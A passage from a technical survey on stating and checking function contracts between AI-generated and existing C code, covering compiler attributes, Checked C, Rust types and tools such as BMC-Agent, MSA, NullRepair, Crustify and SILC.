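An impossible precondition is the easiest case to detect. BMC-Agent, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Model Checking*, can insert `assert(0)`, a check that always fails, immediately after the precondition. If the model checker reports no failure, no state reached that line, so the precondition is impossible. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) describes a similar automatic check in a tool that compares two versions of a program. But this kind of check would accept the partial contradiction above, because a state where `n` is zero satisfies it.

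CNnotator puts the whole program in the prompt to show the model how much memory existing callers supply. When the researchers inspected the contracts by hand, they found that the requirements varied between runs but none conflicted with how the rest of the file used the function.

BMC-Agent makes this comparison automatically. In one example, `read_u32` reads four bytes through a pointer `p`. The language model first proposed the precondition that `p` is not null. The model checker found a failing case, a non-null pointer to fewer than four bytes, but none of the callers in the program could produce it. The language model then changed the precondition to require four readable bytes at `p`. Before accepting such a change, the tool uses a solver to check that no known caller would violate the new precondition. In a run on 600 functions from an operating system written largely by AI, the tool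 rejected 95 proposed changes over 611 rounds of refinement.

This protects current callers but does not find the weakest precondition. If every caller of `array_3` passes an array twice as long as necessary, they all satisfy the 2n contract. A newly generated function may have only one caller, and a library function may have callers outside the program.

Tests with inputs that are known to be valid can fill some of this gap. If a precondition excludes such an input, it is too strong. Wang and colleagues deliberately strengthened 394 preconditions, and their valid test cases exposed 391 of them. They also weakened 62 preconditions, and invalid inputs exposed 46 of those. In one missed case, they had removed the condition N > 0, but every invalid input also broke a second condition, so the contract still rejected it. The researchers made simple edits, such as replacing n ≥ 0 with n > 0, so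 the rates may not hold for mistakes that models make.

Another approach is to aim for the weakest precondition from the start. *FuzzFeed* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) does this for Java programs that work on arrays, using two kinds of fuzzing. One looks for inputs that satisfy the precondition but make the program fail, which would show that the precondition is too weak. The other looks for inputs that work but that the precondition excludes, which would show that it is too strong.

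In their example, a program copies array `a` into array `b` and fails if `b` is not sorted. A third array, `c`, has no effect. GPT-4o's precondition went through four versions:

1. `a` and `b` have the same length, which is not zero, and `c` is at least as long as `a`. Fuzzing found allowed inputs that failed.
2. The model added the condition that `a` is sorted. Fuzzing then found an excluded input that worked, in which `c` was empty.
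3. The model removed the condition on `c`, but also the one about sorting. Fuzzing again found allowed inputs that failed.
4. The model restored the condition about sorting, and neither kind of fuzzing found another problem.

The third version shows why the tool has to repeat both searches after every change.

The same method would show that the 2n contract for `array_3` is stricter than necessary. An array of three elements with `n` equal to 3 violates the contract, but the function runs safely.

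In C, however, a successful run is weaker evidence that a call is allowed. Java throws an exception when an index is out of bounds, while C may continue without any sign of an error. Based on fuzzing, `memcpy(NULL, NULL, 0)` would also seem to be allowed because it usually does nothing, but it is undefined in C23. Ownership is even harder to test this way. If two items share a label, a test that ends when `set_label` returns would miss the later error, and the ownership condition would seem unnecessary.

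## Writing assumptions into annotations and types

Once someone has worked out what a function needs, they still have to write it where a compiler will act on it. *Fill Out All The Margins* (Nyman, Wheeler and Poyarekar, 2026) points out that compilers and static analysers cannot check conventions that exist only in comments.

A compiler can use an annotation or type to warn about code that breaks the stated condition, to add a check that stops the program if the condition fails, or to optimise the code on the assumption that the condition holds. If the condition is wrong, the warnings cause false alarms and the checks stop the program needlessly, but the optimisation can make a safe program unsafe.

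### Null attributes in C

In C, a programmer can attach an attribute to the declaration of `reset_score`:

```c
[[gnu::nonnull (1)]]
void reset_score(struct user *u);
```

The 1 refers to the first argument. According to *Common Attributes*, a chapter of GCC's manual, GCC can use `nonnull` in all three ways. It can warn if it determines that a caller passes null, and a separate option replaces such calls with an instruction that stops the program. But if `find_user` is in another file, GCC usually cannot detect that it may return null, so it accepts `reset_score(find_user(7))` without a warning.

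GCC may also assume inside `reset_score` that `u` is never null. If the function begins with `if (u == NULL) return;`, GCC may delete that line, and a call with a null pointer, which used to do nothing, would then dereference it. The only way to prevent the deletion is to remove the attribute. GCC can warn about the comparison, so the programmer may notice that the guard contradicts the attribute.

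The same risk arises in the GNU C library, which many programs already use. Xi (2023) proposed a patch called *libio* that would mark the file arguments of most of the library's input and output functions as `nonnull`. Most of these functions already crashed on null, but a few, such as `fputs` and `fread`, did not if there was nothing to read or write. Xi acknowledged that the change might break old code that was "already subtly broken", and a reviewer objected that the risk to applications was high.

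C++26, the latest C++ standard, allows a more general precondition in a declaration, such as `pre(u != nullptr)`. GCC 16.1 supports these contracts experimentally.

### Bounds attributes

The declaration of `set_label` needs several attributes:

```c
[[gnu::nonnull (1),
  gnu::nonnull_if_nonzero (2, 3),
  gnu::access (read_write, 1),
  gnu::access (read_only, 2, 3)]]
void set_label(struct item *it, const char *text, size_t len);
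```

The second line allows `text` to be null only if `len` is zero, which matches the new rule for `memcpy`. The last attribute records that the function reads at most `len` bytes from `text`. Both `access` attributes also require initialised memory, so a caller may not pass an item whose label field contains arbitrary bits.

GCC uses the `access` attribute to warn about calls where it can detect that the buffer is too small. According to Oracle, whose engineers work on GCC, the compiler loses the buffer size once it inlines an annotated function into its caller. This known problem has kept projects from adopting the attribute.

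For a pointer stored in a struct, GCC has a different attribute, `counted_by`, which links the pointer to the field that holds its length:

```c
struct pointer_array {
    int *buf __attribute__((counted_by(count)));
    unsigned count;
};
```

In Oracle's example, a program allocates ten elements for `buf` and writes to `buf[12]`. GCC's bounds sanitiser, which adds run-time checks, reports the error only when the attribute is present.

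The programmer has to keep the annotation true. The array must always have at least `count` elements, and the manual requires programs to change `buf` and `count` together by replacing the whole struct. (Oracle's example sets them on two successive lines.) If `struct item` recorded the size of its label this way, every function that replaces a label would have to update the size too. If one didn't, the checks would use the wrong size.

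`counted_by` does not yet work for the parameters of an ordinary C function. An *RFC*, or request for comments, to Clang's developers proposes this form:

```c
void foo(int *__counted_by(N) ptr, size_t N);
```

With the proposed option `-fbounds-safety`, Clang would check the bounds every time the program dereferences `ptr`. Clang's main version did not yet support the annotation in function signatures in March 2026, according to a patch by flash1729 (2026). The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Security features status update* (2025) listed the option as "in progress" for Clang and "needed" for GCC.

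### Ownership attributes

Ownership attributes describe which function supplies a block of memory and which one frees it. Clang's version could describe a pair of functions that create and destroy items:

```c
struct item *new_item(void)
    __attribute__((ownership_returns(item)));
void free_item(struct item *it)
    __attribute__((ownership_takes(item, 1)));
```

The word `item` in the brackets is a label the programmer chooses. Clang's static analyser can then report a program that never frees an item, frees it twice, uses it after freeing it, or passes it to the wrong function. *Compiler Annotations for C and C++*, a draft guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also describes `ownership_holds`, for a function that keeps a pointer and frees it later. `set_label` would need this attribute if it stored `text` itself instead of copying it.

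None of these attributes can describe what the real `set_label` frees, because they refer to arguments by position and `set_label` frees a field inside its first argument.

Support differs between the two compilers. OpenSSF is the source for the first three rows below:

| Annotation | What it records | GCC | Clang |
|---|---|---|---|
| `access` | How a function uses a pointer argument, and the maximum size | From 10 | – |
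| `malloc(f)` | That `f` frees the memory the function returns | From 11 | From 21, without GCC's mismatch warnings |
| `ownership_returns`, `ownership_takes`, `ownership_holds` | Which function supplies, frees or keeps the memory | – | From 20.1 |
| `counted_by` on a pointer in a struct | The number of elements | From 16 | From 21 |
| `counted_by` on a function parameter | The number of elements | – | In progress |

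Projects that must compile with older compiler versions can hide an attribute behind a macro. Linux does this with `__counted_by_ptr`, which expands to nothing if the compiler doesn't support the attribute (code quoted in Wendling, 2026, *Compiler Attributes*). Whether a source file gets the extra checks therefore depends on the compiler.

### Checked C and the 3C tool

Checked C, a dialect that Microsoft Research began developing in 2015, makes bounds part of a pointer's type. Machiry, Kastner and colleagues (2022), in *C to Checked C by 3C*, describe its three pointer types: `ptr<T>` for a single object, `array_ptr<T>` for an array, and `nt_array_ptr<T>` for an array that ends in a zero, such as a string. The declaration of `set_label` could be:

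```c
void set_label(ptr<struct item> it,
               array_ptr<const char> text : count(len),
               size_t len);
```

A caller must now supply an array with at least `len` elements. If the compiler cannot confirm this, the programmer can add a cast that checks it at run time. The compiler also adds a null check before each dereference and a bounds check if the pointer refers to an array. It then removes the checks it can prove unnecessary. On a small set of benchmarks, the remaining checks slowed programs by 8.6% on average and by 49.3% in one case.

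`ptr` allows null, so a null `it` stops the program inside `set_label` instead of causing a compile error at the call. Checked C also doesn't track lifetimes. A pointer to a freed label still has an address and a length, so it passes the null and bounds checks.

A programmer can convert a program one pointer at a time. Code that uses only checked pointers can form a checked region, and any remaining bounds error must come from code outside such regions. To call an unconverted function from a checked region, a programmer gives it an interop type, which the compiler accepts without verifying. If an interop type requires eight elements but the function uses ten, a checked caller can pass an array of eight and the compiler will not report an error.

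The 3C tool uses static analysis to add these types automatically. Across 11 programs, it converted 67.9% of pointers to checked types and inferred bounds for 77.3% of those that needed them. 3C follows an array's size from where the program allocates the array to the functions that use it. It cannot infer a bound that involves arithmetic, such as `n * 2`, and it cannot add a length parameter to a function that lacks one.

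### How MSA fills in missing bounds

Mohammed, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs*, present a tool called MSA that uses GPT-4 for the bounds 3C leaves out. It works as follows:

1. MSA runs 3C and keeps the annotations that 3C derives soundly, but not its guesses.
2. It records which functions, types and global variables use which others, then sorts them so that each function comes after those it calls.
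3. For each function, GPT-4 receives a short guide to Checked C, the function's code, the declarations it depends on, and any changes already made to those declarations.
4. GPT-4 proposes ten edits, and MSA takes a majority vote.

The prompt tells GPT-4 to leave a pointer alone if it is unsure. If the function's code does not reveal the length of an array parameter, GPT-4 should add a parameter for it. Mohammed and colleagues show why this is necessary with a function from the programming language Lua:

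```c
static int countint(lua_Integer key, unsigned int *nums)
```

`countint` adds one to an element of `nums`, at a position it calculates from `key`. Nothing in the function gives the array's length, so the converted version has an extra parameter, `count_nums`. `numusehash`, which calls `countint`, receives the array from its own caller, so it needs the extra parameter too. `rehash` creates the array with `MAXABITS + 1` elements and can pass that number down. With function summaries, a condition also moves up the call chain, but here the functions themselves change so that the compiler can check it.

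The researchers tested MSA on five real programs where 3C had done poorly. Of the 1,167 bounds they counted as necessary, 3C had found 245. MSA proposed 877 of the remaining 922, and the researchers judged 797 of them correct, which is 86% of what 3C had missed.

Most of the task was easier than that percentage suggests. Two thirds of the correct annotations (532) were `count(0)` on a string, which means only that the string ends in a zero. For ordinary arrays, where the model has to find an actual length, MSA got 212 of 272 right (78%).

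The mistakes mostly involved unusual access patterns. For example, one function in Lua reads the `n` elements before a pointer called `top`, but GPT-4 annotated `top` with `count(n)`, which covers the `n` elements after it.

Splitting the program up helped even when it could fit in one prompt. On four small programs, MSA found 46 of 53 bounds correctly, compared with 19 when GPT-4 received the whole program at once.

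### What the Checked C compiler guarantees

*LLM Assistance for Memory Safety* (Mohammed et al., ICSE 2025) argues that a wrong annotation cannot compromise memory safety because the compiler enforces the bounds anyway. If GPT-4 makes a bound too small, for example, the program stops at a valid access, which is a fault but not a memory error.

The guarantee covers only bounds and null, and only checked code. Programmers can also bypass the compiler. When the researchers finished converting vsftpd, a file server of about 15,000 lines, the compiler rejected code like this:

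```c
if (p[0] != '-') { ... }
else { /* uses p[1] */ }
```

Reading `p[1]` is safe because `p` is a string that starts with `-`, so at least one more element must follow. The compiler could not infer this, so the researchers added a cast that tells it to assume the bound. Nothing checks whether such a cast is correct.

Porting vsftpd took 426 edits. MSA, including its 3C stage, made 250 of them, and the researchers made the other 176 by hand, mostly to get the code to compile. The ported server ran without failing any of the added checks.

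### Nullness checkers in Java

Checked C accepts a possibly null pointer and stops the program if it turns out to be null. Nullness checkers for Java, such as Uber's NullAway, catch this error before the code runs. They treat nullability as part of a type. `@Nullable` marks a value that may be null, and an unmarked parameter, field or return value counts as non-null. The checker reports an error if code dereferences a nullable value without first checking it for null, or passes it where a non-null value is required.

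In a Java version of the running example, `findUser` would return a `@Nullable` result and `resetScore` would take an ordinary parameter. The checker would then reject `resetScore(findUser(7))`, even if user 7 always exists. With GCC's `nonnull`, by contrast, the compiler warns only if it has evidence of a null.

This strictness makes the checkers hard to introduce into an existing program. Inference tools can add most of the annotations, but *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (Karimipour, Joos et al., 2025) found that 24.8% of the initial errors in 12 Java projects remained after inference. These included both real bugs and false alarms, and someone had to change the code to remove them.

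Their tool, NullRepair, takes each remaining error through a series of steps based on how the researchers had fixed 200 such errors by hand:

1. If a standard rewrite applies, NullRepair uses it. For example, it replaces `x.equals(y)` with `Objects.equals(x, y)`, which accepts null.
2. Otherwise, it asks a language model whether the value can really be null at that point. If the model answers no, the tool inserts a cast that silences the checker.
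3. If a `@Nullable` annotation would remove the error, the tool adds one and then deals with any new errors this causes.
4. If none of this works, it finds places in the project that already handle the same value safely, and asks the model to write a fix in the same style.

In the paper's example, one method calls `getMapView()` and uses the result without a check. Another method in the project checks the same result and returns the point (−1, −1) if it is null. NullRepair copies this behaviour. A simple prompt instead produced a patch that skipped the call and returned, which satisfied the checker but did not match how the rest of the project treats a missing map.

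With GPT-5.1, NullRepair removed 704 of 1,119 errors (63%). After all its patches were applied, every test still passed in 10 of the 12 projects, and at least 98% passed in the other two. Two simpler methods removed more errors, 72% with a single prompt per error and 78% with a general coding agent, but each method's patches caused test failures in eight projects.

One failure shows why the higher percentages are misleading. The checker reported a method that returned null when it could not find a channel, because the method's return type was non-null. Both simpler approaches replaced the null with an exception. The caller relied on the null to know when to create a new channel, so it could no longer create any. NullRepair proposed no patch for this error.

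The second step is a weak point in NullRepair's method because the checker accepts the cast without verifying it. If the model wrongly concludes that a value cannot be null, the annotation hides a real error instead of recording an assumption.

### References and ownership in Rust

In Rust, the types of ordinary code cover most of what `set_label` needs:

```rust
struct Item { label: Option<Vec<u8>> }

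fn set_label(it: &mut Item, text: &[u8]) {
    it.label = Some(text.to_vec());
}
```

A Rust reference, such as `&Item` or `&mut Item`, is never null. A value that may be absent must have an `Option` type, and the programmer has to handle the empty case before using the value. The label is an `Option` because a new item has no label. A slice, `&[u8]`, includes its length, so a caller cannot pass the wrong `len`.

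`Vec<u8>` is a block of bytes that belongs to the item. Every value in Rust has one owner, and Rust frees the value when the owner goes away or, as here, is assigned a new value. Other code can only borrow the value through a reference, and the compiler rejects any reference that could outlive what it refers to. The compiler also allows either one mutable reference to a value or any number of shared ones at any one time.

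The last rule catches the aliasing error from the C version. To remove the first character of a label, a caller would have to pass both a mutable reference to the item and a slice of its current label. The compiler rejects this call, even though the Rust function copies the text first and would produce the right label.

The three interfaces cover different conditions:

| Condition | C with GCC attributes | Checked C | Rust |
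|---|---|---|---|
| `it` is not null | Stated, with a warning if GCC can see a null | Not stated, but a null stops the program | Enforced by the type |
| `text` has `len` readable bytes | Stated, with a warning in some cases | Stated and enforced | The slice includes its length |
| `len + 1` does not overflow | Not stated | Not stated | Does not arise |
| Nobody has freed the memory | Not stated | Not stated | Enforced by the compiler |
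| The item owns its old label | Not stated | Not stated | Enforced by the type |
| `text` is not part of the old label | Not stated | Not stated | Enforced by the compiler |
| What happens if memory runs out | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

By default, a Rust program stops if memory runs out, but function signatures don't show this. Rust also permits some memory leaks in safe code, for example when two reference-counted objects refer to each other.

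### When a wrong type makes code unsafe

Rust's guarantees assume that every reference is valid, so a translator from C has to decide whether each pointer meets that assumption. c2rust turns a C pointer into `&T` if its analysis finds that the pointer is never null, and into `Option<&T>` otherwise.

If c2rust wrongly chooses `&T`, the effect depends on where the caller is, as Galois explains. Take the guarded version of `reset_score`, which accepts null and does nothing. Suppose c2rust decides that `u` is never null and gives it a plain reference type:

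- If the caller is part of the translated program, c2rust adds a call to `unwrap()` there, which takes the value out of an `Option`. When `find_user` returns nothing, `unwrap()` causes a panic, Rust's controlled way of stopping. The C program would have continued.
- If the caller is outside code that c2rust cannot see, such as a C program using the library, it can still pass null. Null is not a legal value for `&T`, so this is undefined behaviour.

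The original C function was safe in both cases, so Galois considers an accurate analysis much more important for functions that outside code can call.

### Generating safe Rust interfaces for C libraries

A project can also leave a C library as it is and write Rust functions, called bindings, that call it. The interface can then use Rust's types, though the implementation still depends on C's unwritten conventions. Bindings are easy to get wrong. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 Rust libraries that call foreign functions.

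Crustify generates these bindings with language-model agents. Before an agent wraps a function or type, it must determine the ownership of every pointer involved. It reads every path on which the C code stores, copies, passes on or frees the pointer, and gives this evidence more weight than names and comments. The agent then records whether the pointer may be null, whether it refers to one object or an array, who owns the memory, and which functions create and free it. These records go into a shared store that later agents use. The store rejects inconsistent entries, such as a destructor that does not own its argument, but it cannot detect entries that are consistent but false.

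In C, who owns a pointer can depend on how a function is called. In ffmpeg, a video library, the function `av_dict_set` takes ownership of the strings passed to it only if the caller sets a flag. One Rust signature cannot express both possibilities safely, so Crustify creates a separate function for each. An item whose label is sometimes a string literal and sometimes a heap block would need similar treatment.

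Rust's optimiser relies on the rule about mutable references, but the C library may keep its own pointers to the same memory. Crustify therefore never creates an ordinary Rust reference to memory that C may also use, except for global data that no longer changes. It uses handles instead, and the compiler still prevents them from outliving the object.

Momeu and colleagues used Crustify on ffmpeg and on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, mainly with Claude Opus 5.5:

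| | libgit2 | ffmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public interface wrapped | 41.9% | 42.8% |
| Time | 51.9 hours | 58.9 hours |
| Cost of the models | $2,308 | $2,120 |
| Public functions that are still unsafe to call | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Defects fixed in review that caused undefined behaviour | 8 | 13 |

The fourth row leaves out functions that only convert between Rust and C values, and methods that Crustify's own library requires to be unsafe.

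The last row is the best evidence about the agents' accuracy. A Rust program could trigger each of these 21 errors, and reviewing agents reproduced every one with a test. So the first set of agents sometimes wrote an interface that was less safe than its types implied. More such errors may remain, because the tests ran only 46% of the lines in libgit2 and 67% of those in libavutil, the only part of ffmpeg wrapped so far.

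### Rust's "Safety" sections

Some conditions do not fit into a Rust type. If C code needs to call `set_label`, for example, the function has to accept raw pointers, which can be null or refer to freed memory. Rust programmers mark such a function `unsafe` and, by convention, list its conditions under the heading "Safety":

```rust
/// # Safety
/// - `it` must point to a live, initialised `Item` that
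///   nothing else uses during the call.
/// - `text` must point to `len` readable bytes outside the
///   item's current label. It must not be null, even if
///   `len` is 0.
pub unsafe fn set_label_raw(it: *mut Item, text: *const u8, len: usize) {
    // SAFETY: the caller guarantees the conditions above.
    unsafe { set_label(&mut *it, std::slice::from_raw_parts(text, len)) }
}
```

The rule about null comes from `from_raw_parts`, which builds a slice and requires a non-null pointer even when the slice is empty. A C program that represents an empty string as a null pointer and a length of zero would break this rule, although the new C rule allows the same values in `memcpy`.

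A caller of an unsafe Rust function has to write `unsafe` around the call, which makes it hard to overlook that the function has conditions. But the compiler does not check the conditions listed in the function's "Safety" section. Clippy, Rust's standard checker for common mistakes, can report that a "Safety" section or comment is missing, but not that it is wrong.

Developers have tried several ways to make these conditions machine-readable. Kani, a model checker for Rust, accepts preconditions as attributes in the code and checks them, and Rust itself has an experimental attribute for the same purpose. It is easy to write such an attribute for "`len` is below a limit", but much harder for "nothing else uses this item during the call". In a simpler proposal, called safety tags, each condition has a short name and the caller lists the names of those it has dealt with. A tool can then find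 conditions missing from the list, but a person still has to judge whether the listed ones hold.

Crustify similarly uses Rust's type system to turn each kind of obligation, such as "this C function frees this type of object", into a named declaration that the binding makes once per type. A reviewer can then check a fixed set of declarations against the C code instead of reading every function that touches a pointer.

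### Cost and partial adoption

Annotating a newly generated function takes little work. The attributes for `set_label` take four lines, and a model could write them together with the code. Most of the work is in the existing program, as the 426 edits to vsftpd and the remaining quarter of the Java errors show. Replacing the existing code altogether would take far more work, and Nyman and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.4 trillion for rewriting the world's C and C++.

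Most projects will therefore annotate only part of their code, and how much this helps depends partly on what a missing annotation means. In C, a reader cannot tell from a missing annotation whether a pointer may be null. A Java checker treats an unannotated reference as non-null and reports code that conflicts with that assumption, which exposes the gaps but produces many errors at first. In a partly converted Checked C program, unannotated pointers get no checks.

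Even so, a few annotations can be worthwhile where generated and existing code meet. A person or model writing the next caller can then read the condition in the declaration without reading the function's body. That should make the caller safer, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

The choice of annotation should also depend on how sure the programmer is of the assumption. A condition that a model proposed and nobody has proved is a reasonable basis for a warning or a run-time check, but a poor one for `nonnull` on a function with a null guard or for a plain Rust reference in an interface that C code can call, because the compiler may then remove the protection the original code had.

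## Detecting a mismatch and deciding which side must fix it

A stated contract protects a program only if someone checks the calls against it. A call between generated and existing code is a mismatch if the state at the call does not guarantee the callee's precondition, or if what the callee returns or leaves allocated breaks something the caller relies on. The generated function can be either the callee or the caller.

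In separation logic, let {P} f {Q} be the callee's contract, S the memory just before the call, and R the memory the caller expects afterwards. The two sides fit if there is a left-over part F for which

S ⊢ P * F and Q * F ⊢ R

For `reset_score(find_user(7))`, the left condition fails because S allows a null pointer and P does not. If `reset_score` freed a record that the caller still needed, the right condition would fail because R would include a live record and Q would not. A leak also breaks the right condition because Q * F then describes memory that R omits.

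A failed condition does not prove that the program will go wrong. If user 7 always exists, S was too weak a description of the program.

### Checking calls against a contract

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, add contracts to ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C. ESBMC first checks a function alone. It assumes the precondition, runs the body, and checks the postcondition. It also checks that the function changed only the variables its contract lists. At each call, it then replaces the body with three steps:

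1. Check that the precondition holds.
2. Give arbitrary values to the result and to everything the contract lets the function change.
3. Assume the postcondition.

With contracts for both functions, the running example becomes roughly this:

```c
struct user *u = any_pointer();      /* result of find_user(7) */
assume(u == NULL || is_record(u));   /* postcondition of find_user */
assert(u != NULL);                   /* precondition of reset_score */
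```

`assume` discards every run in which its condition is false. A null `u` satisfies the assumption but fails the assertion, so the checker reports the mismatch without analyzing either function's body.

Using contracts can save a lot of time, because without them a bounded model checker copies the function's loops into its formula again at every call. One test used a function from ML-KEM, an encryption standard, that processes 256 numbers and has four calls. Without contracts, ESBMC did not finish in ten minutes, and CBMC, a similar tool, took almost exactly ten minutes. With contracts, ESBMC took 105 seconds and CBMC took 240 seconds.

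The separate check of the body has to pay for itself, though. If it takes time T_E, and each call takes T_D with the body and T_R with the contract, contracts save time once the number of calls exceeds

T_E / (T_D − T_R)

In one synthetic test, checking a function against its contract took 1.79 seconds. Checking each call took 0.60 seconds with the function's body and 0.005 seconds with its contract, so using the contract breaks even at about three calls. A newly generated function may have only one. But in four of six competition programs, contracts were faster even for a single call, because checking the function alone was much easier than checking it inside its caller.

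If a function's postcondition is too weak, a checker analyzing its callers considers results that the function never returns and may raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a memory allocator that hands out successive slices of an array. A contract that said only "the position increases" would be true, but a caller could not use it to prove that two slices do not overlap.

Many contracts have no postcondition, including 68 of the 197 in mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM. A tool can still use such a contract to check a caller's arguments, but the contract specifies nothing about the result. Generated code annotated only with preconditions will have the same problem.

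ESBMC's support for pointers is also incomplete. A contract can require a buffer of a certain length, but because of a defect, ESBMC does not check the length at calls, so the researchers wrote `p != NULL` instead. ESBMC also ignores heap memory when it checks which variables a function changed, so a function that appended a node to a list without declaring the change would pass. CBMC checks every write and would catch the undeclared change.

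### When part of the program is missing

A tool or a person often has to judge a call without seeing all the code it depends on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, argue that a claim about such a fragment is correct only relative to what the missing code is allowed to do. They call each way of filling in the missing code a completion, and the set of allowed completions a completion model, M:

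- "The fragment has a bug" is true if at least one completion in M has the bug.
- "The fragment is safe" is true if every completion in M is safe.

Their main example is an AI-generated bug report that somebody submitted to the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data. The report concerned this code, shown here in shortened form:

```c
char keyval[40];
result = Curl_base64_encode(rand, sizeof(rand), &randstr, &randlen);
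if (result)
    return result;
if (randlen >= sizeof(keyval))
    return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;
strcpy(keyval, randstr);
```

`Curl_base64_encode` turns random bytes into text, and `strcpy` copies that text into `keyval` until it reaches a zero byte. According to the report, the copy could overflow `keyval`.

If the missing function follows its usual contract, the report is wrong. The text ends in a zero byte and `randlen` is its true length, so the `if` statement stops any text that would not fit. But if M contains every function that compiles, the report is right, because one of those functions could return 40 characters with no zero byte and set `randlen` to 20. The check would then pass, and `strcpy` would write past the end of `keyval`.

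The two readings differ by exactly the unstated conditions. For a particular program, only one completion counts, and the real `Curl_base64_encode` does keep the usual contract. A completion model matters when the code is unavailable, does not exist yet, or is too large to read.

Liu and colleagues built a tool, WitGen, in which a coding agent has to back up a bug report by writing the missing code and an input that triggers the bug. A separate program, such as a memory-error detector, confirms the result. Running on GPT-5.4, WitGen produced working demonstrations for 43 of 50 real vulnerabilities. For 12 reports that curl's developers had rejected, the outcome depended on what the agent could assume:

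| Missing code the agent could write | Rejected reports with a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Anything that compiles | 10 of 12 |
| Whatever the model considers plausible | 4 of 12 |
| Plausible code that also meets an added condition | 0 of 12 |

The researchers chose the added conditions to match the developers' view, so the zero is not surprising, but it confirms that one stated condition can settle each disagreement. The four conditions concerned space in a buffer, use of a single thread, the range of a time value, and the state of curl's cookie list.

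In the buffer case, the implicit assumption is that the caller has checked for space. curl's `storebuffer` function writes one character and moves a pointer forward without checking. The agent wrote a caller that allocated one byte and called the function twice, which caused an overflow. The developers replied that callers must check for space first. Both were right, because `storebuffer` has a latent bug that curl's own callers do not trigger. A new caller written by a person or a model could trigger it.

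### How SILC assigns responsibility

When a tool finds a mismatch and there is no contract, it still has to decide which side to hold responsible. Lin and colleagues designed SILC for this. Once per project, a developer lists the kinds of bug to look for and the response to each, such as stopping or freeing the leaked memory. The developer also marks the generated functions. SILC then does the following:

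1. It summarises the generated function using Pulse's method, which finds missing preconditions by bi-abduction.
2. It analyses the existing code, using that summary at each call.
3. When it finds a manifest bug, it compares the side whose code fails with the side responsible for the memory involved.
4. If they differ, SILC treats the bug as a result of the integration and puts a guard wrapper around the call.

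To make the comparison possible, Lin and colleagues add two predicates to separation logic:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| World(E, P, S) | The code under analysis belongs to side E. For bugs of kind P, the response is S. |
| Blame(X, E, β, S) | Side E is responsible for resource X. If the unsafe condition β holds, the response is S. |

Responsibility follows what the paper calls the "dish-washing principle": the side that last accessed a resource answers for it. Take the function `set`, which stores a number through a pointer. Leaving out the bug kinds and responses, its safe summary becomes:

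```text
[x ↦ X * v ↦ V * X ↦ W * World(generated) * Blame(X, unknown)]
    set(x, v)
[ok: x ↦ X * v ↦ V * X ↦ V * World(generated) * Blame(X, generated)]
```

Before the call, the analyser has not determined which side is responsible for the cell at X. After the call, the generated code is responsible, because `set` has written to the cell. The analyser infers the first Blame predicate as a missing part, just as it infers that `x` must point to a live cell. Reading or freeing a cell transfers responsibility in the same way.

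A failed access does not transfer responsibility. If `x` is null, the store fails in generated code, but the side that last handled the pointer successfully remains responsible. SILC can therefore distinguish where an error occurs from where the bad value came from.

The last-access rule has one exception. Once generated code is responsible for a resource, it stays responsible even if it calls existing functions that access the resource. Lin and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a developer may have "zero trust" in generated code. As a result, an old bug in an existing function can count against a generated function that calls it.

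According to the published algorithm, SILC adds a wrapper only when the two sides differ. If a generated function dereferenced the result of its own failed `malloc`, SILC would not add one, because the same side would be responsible for both the pointer and the error. The paper's results do not count such bugs separately.

### From a path condition to a guard wrapper

A wrapper should intervene only on the path that leads to the error, so SILC has to turn a logical formula into a test in C. How it does this depends on which way the bad resource travels.

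If the resource goes into the generated function, SILC starts from the precondition of the summary's error case. It replaces the descriptions of memory with null tests and the function's parameters with the call's arguments, then puts the resulting test before the call. If the resource comes out of the generated function, SILC combines the condition under which the function last accessed the resource with the condition under which the existing code goes wrong, and puts the remedy after the call.

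Finally, SILC replaces the logical values with program variables. For example, if `x` points to a cell that contains the address Y, "Y is not null" becomes `*x != NULL`.

Reducing memory descriptions to null tests loses information, because a pointer to a freed block passes a null test. SILC covers use-after-free errors too, but neither of the two wrappers in the paper deals with one.

### GPAC: a null pointer on the second pass

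In the GPAC multimedia framework, a loop processes the parts of a Flash file. At each frame, the existing code passes a buffer to the generated function `swf_svg_add_iso_sample`, which copies it with `memcpy`. The zero-length copy example comes from this code. By the second frame, the pointer is null and the size is zero.

Pulse reports this error in the loop, several calls above the `memcpy`, which leaves a developer to trace the pointer by hand. SILC uses the function's summary, which has an error case for null `data`, to connect the report to the `memcpy`. Under the last-access rule, the existing code is responsible for the pointer because it set the pointer to null. The failure occurs in the generated code, so the sides differ and SILC adds a wrapper. With some arguments left out, it works like this:

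```c
GF_Err guarded_add_sample(void *user, const u8 *buffer, u32 size) {
    if (buffer != NULL)
        return swf_svg_add_iso_sample(user, buffer, size);
    return GF_BAD_PARAM;              /* block the unsafe call */
}
```

The human-written version of this function also had a null-pointer bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6062* (2024), a vulnerability database entry, rates it medium severity (5.5). VulDB's *提交 #356314* (2024), a submission about the same bug, gives the error message "null pointer passed as argument 2, which is declared to never be null". Run-time checkers for undefined behaviour print this message whenever such an argument is null, even if the program would copy zero bytes and continue.

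### openNDS: a leaked struct member

openNDS, the source of the `t_client` example, controls access to public networks. When a new client is on its blocked list, the existing code calls the generated function `_client_list_free_node`, which leaks the `cpi_query` member. Pulse reports the leak at the end of the existing function that adds clients, and not in the function that should have freed the member.

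The generated function never touches the leaked block. If SILC looked only at who last accessed that block, it would probably hold the existing code responsible. It instead tracks the last function to modify the data structure that contains the pointer, which is `_client_list_free_node`. The leak shows up in existing code, so the sides differ again, and SILC adds a wrapper that works like this:

```c
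void guarded_free_node(t_client *c) {
    void *member = c->cpi_query;      /* save the pointer */
    _client_list_free_node(c);        /* generated function */
    free(member);                     /* release what it missed */
}
```

The wrapper saves the pointer first because reading `c->cpi_query` after the call would be a use-after-free.

### How many bugs SILC blocked

Lin and colleagues report the share of manifest bugs that SILC blocked in each project, separately for each model and set of functions. Converting these shares back to numbers and adding them up gives the following:

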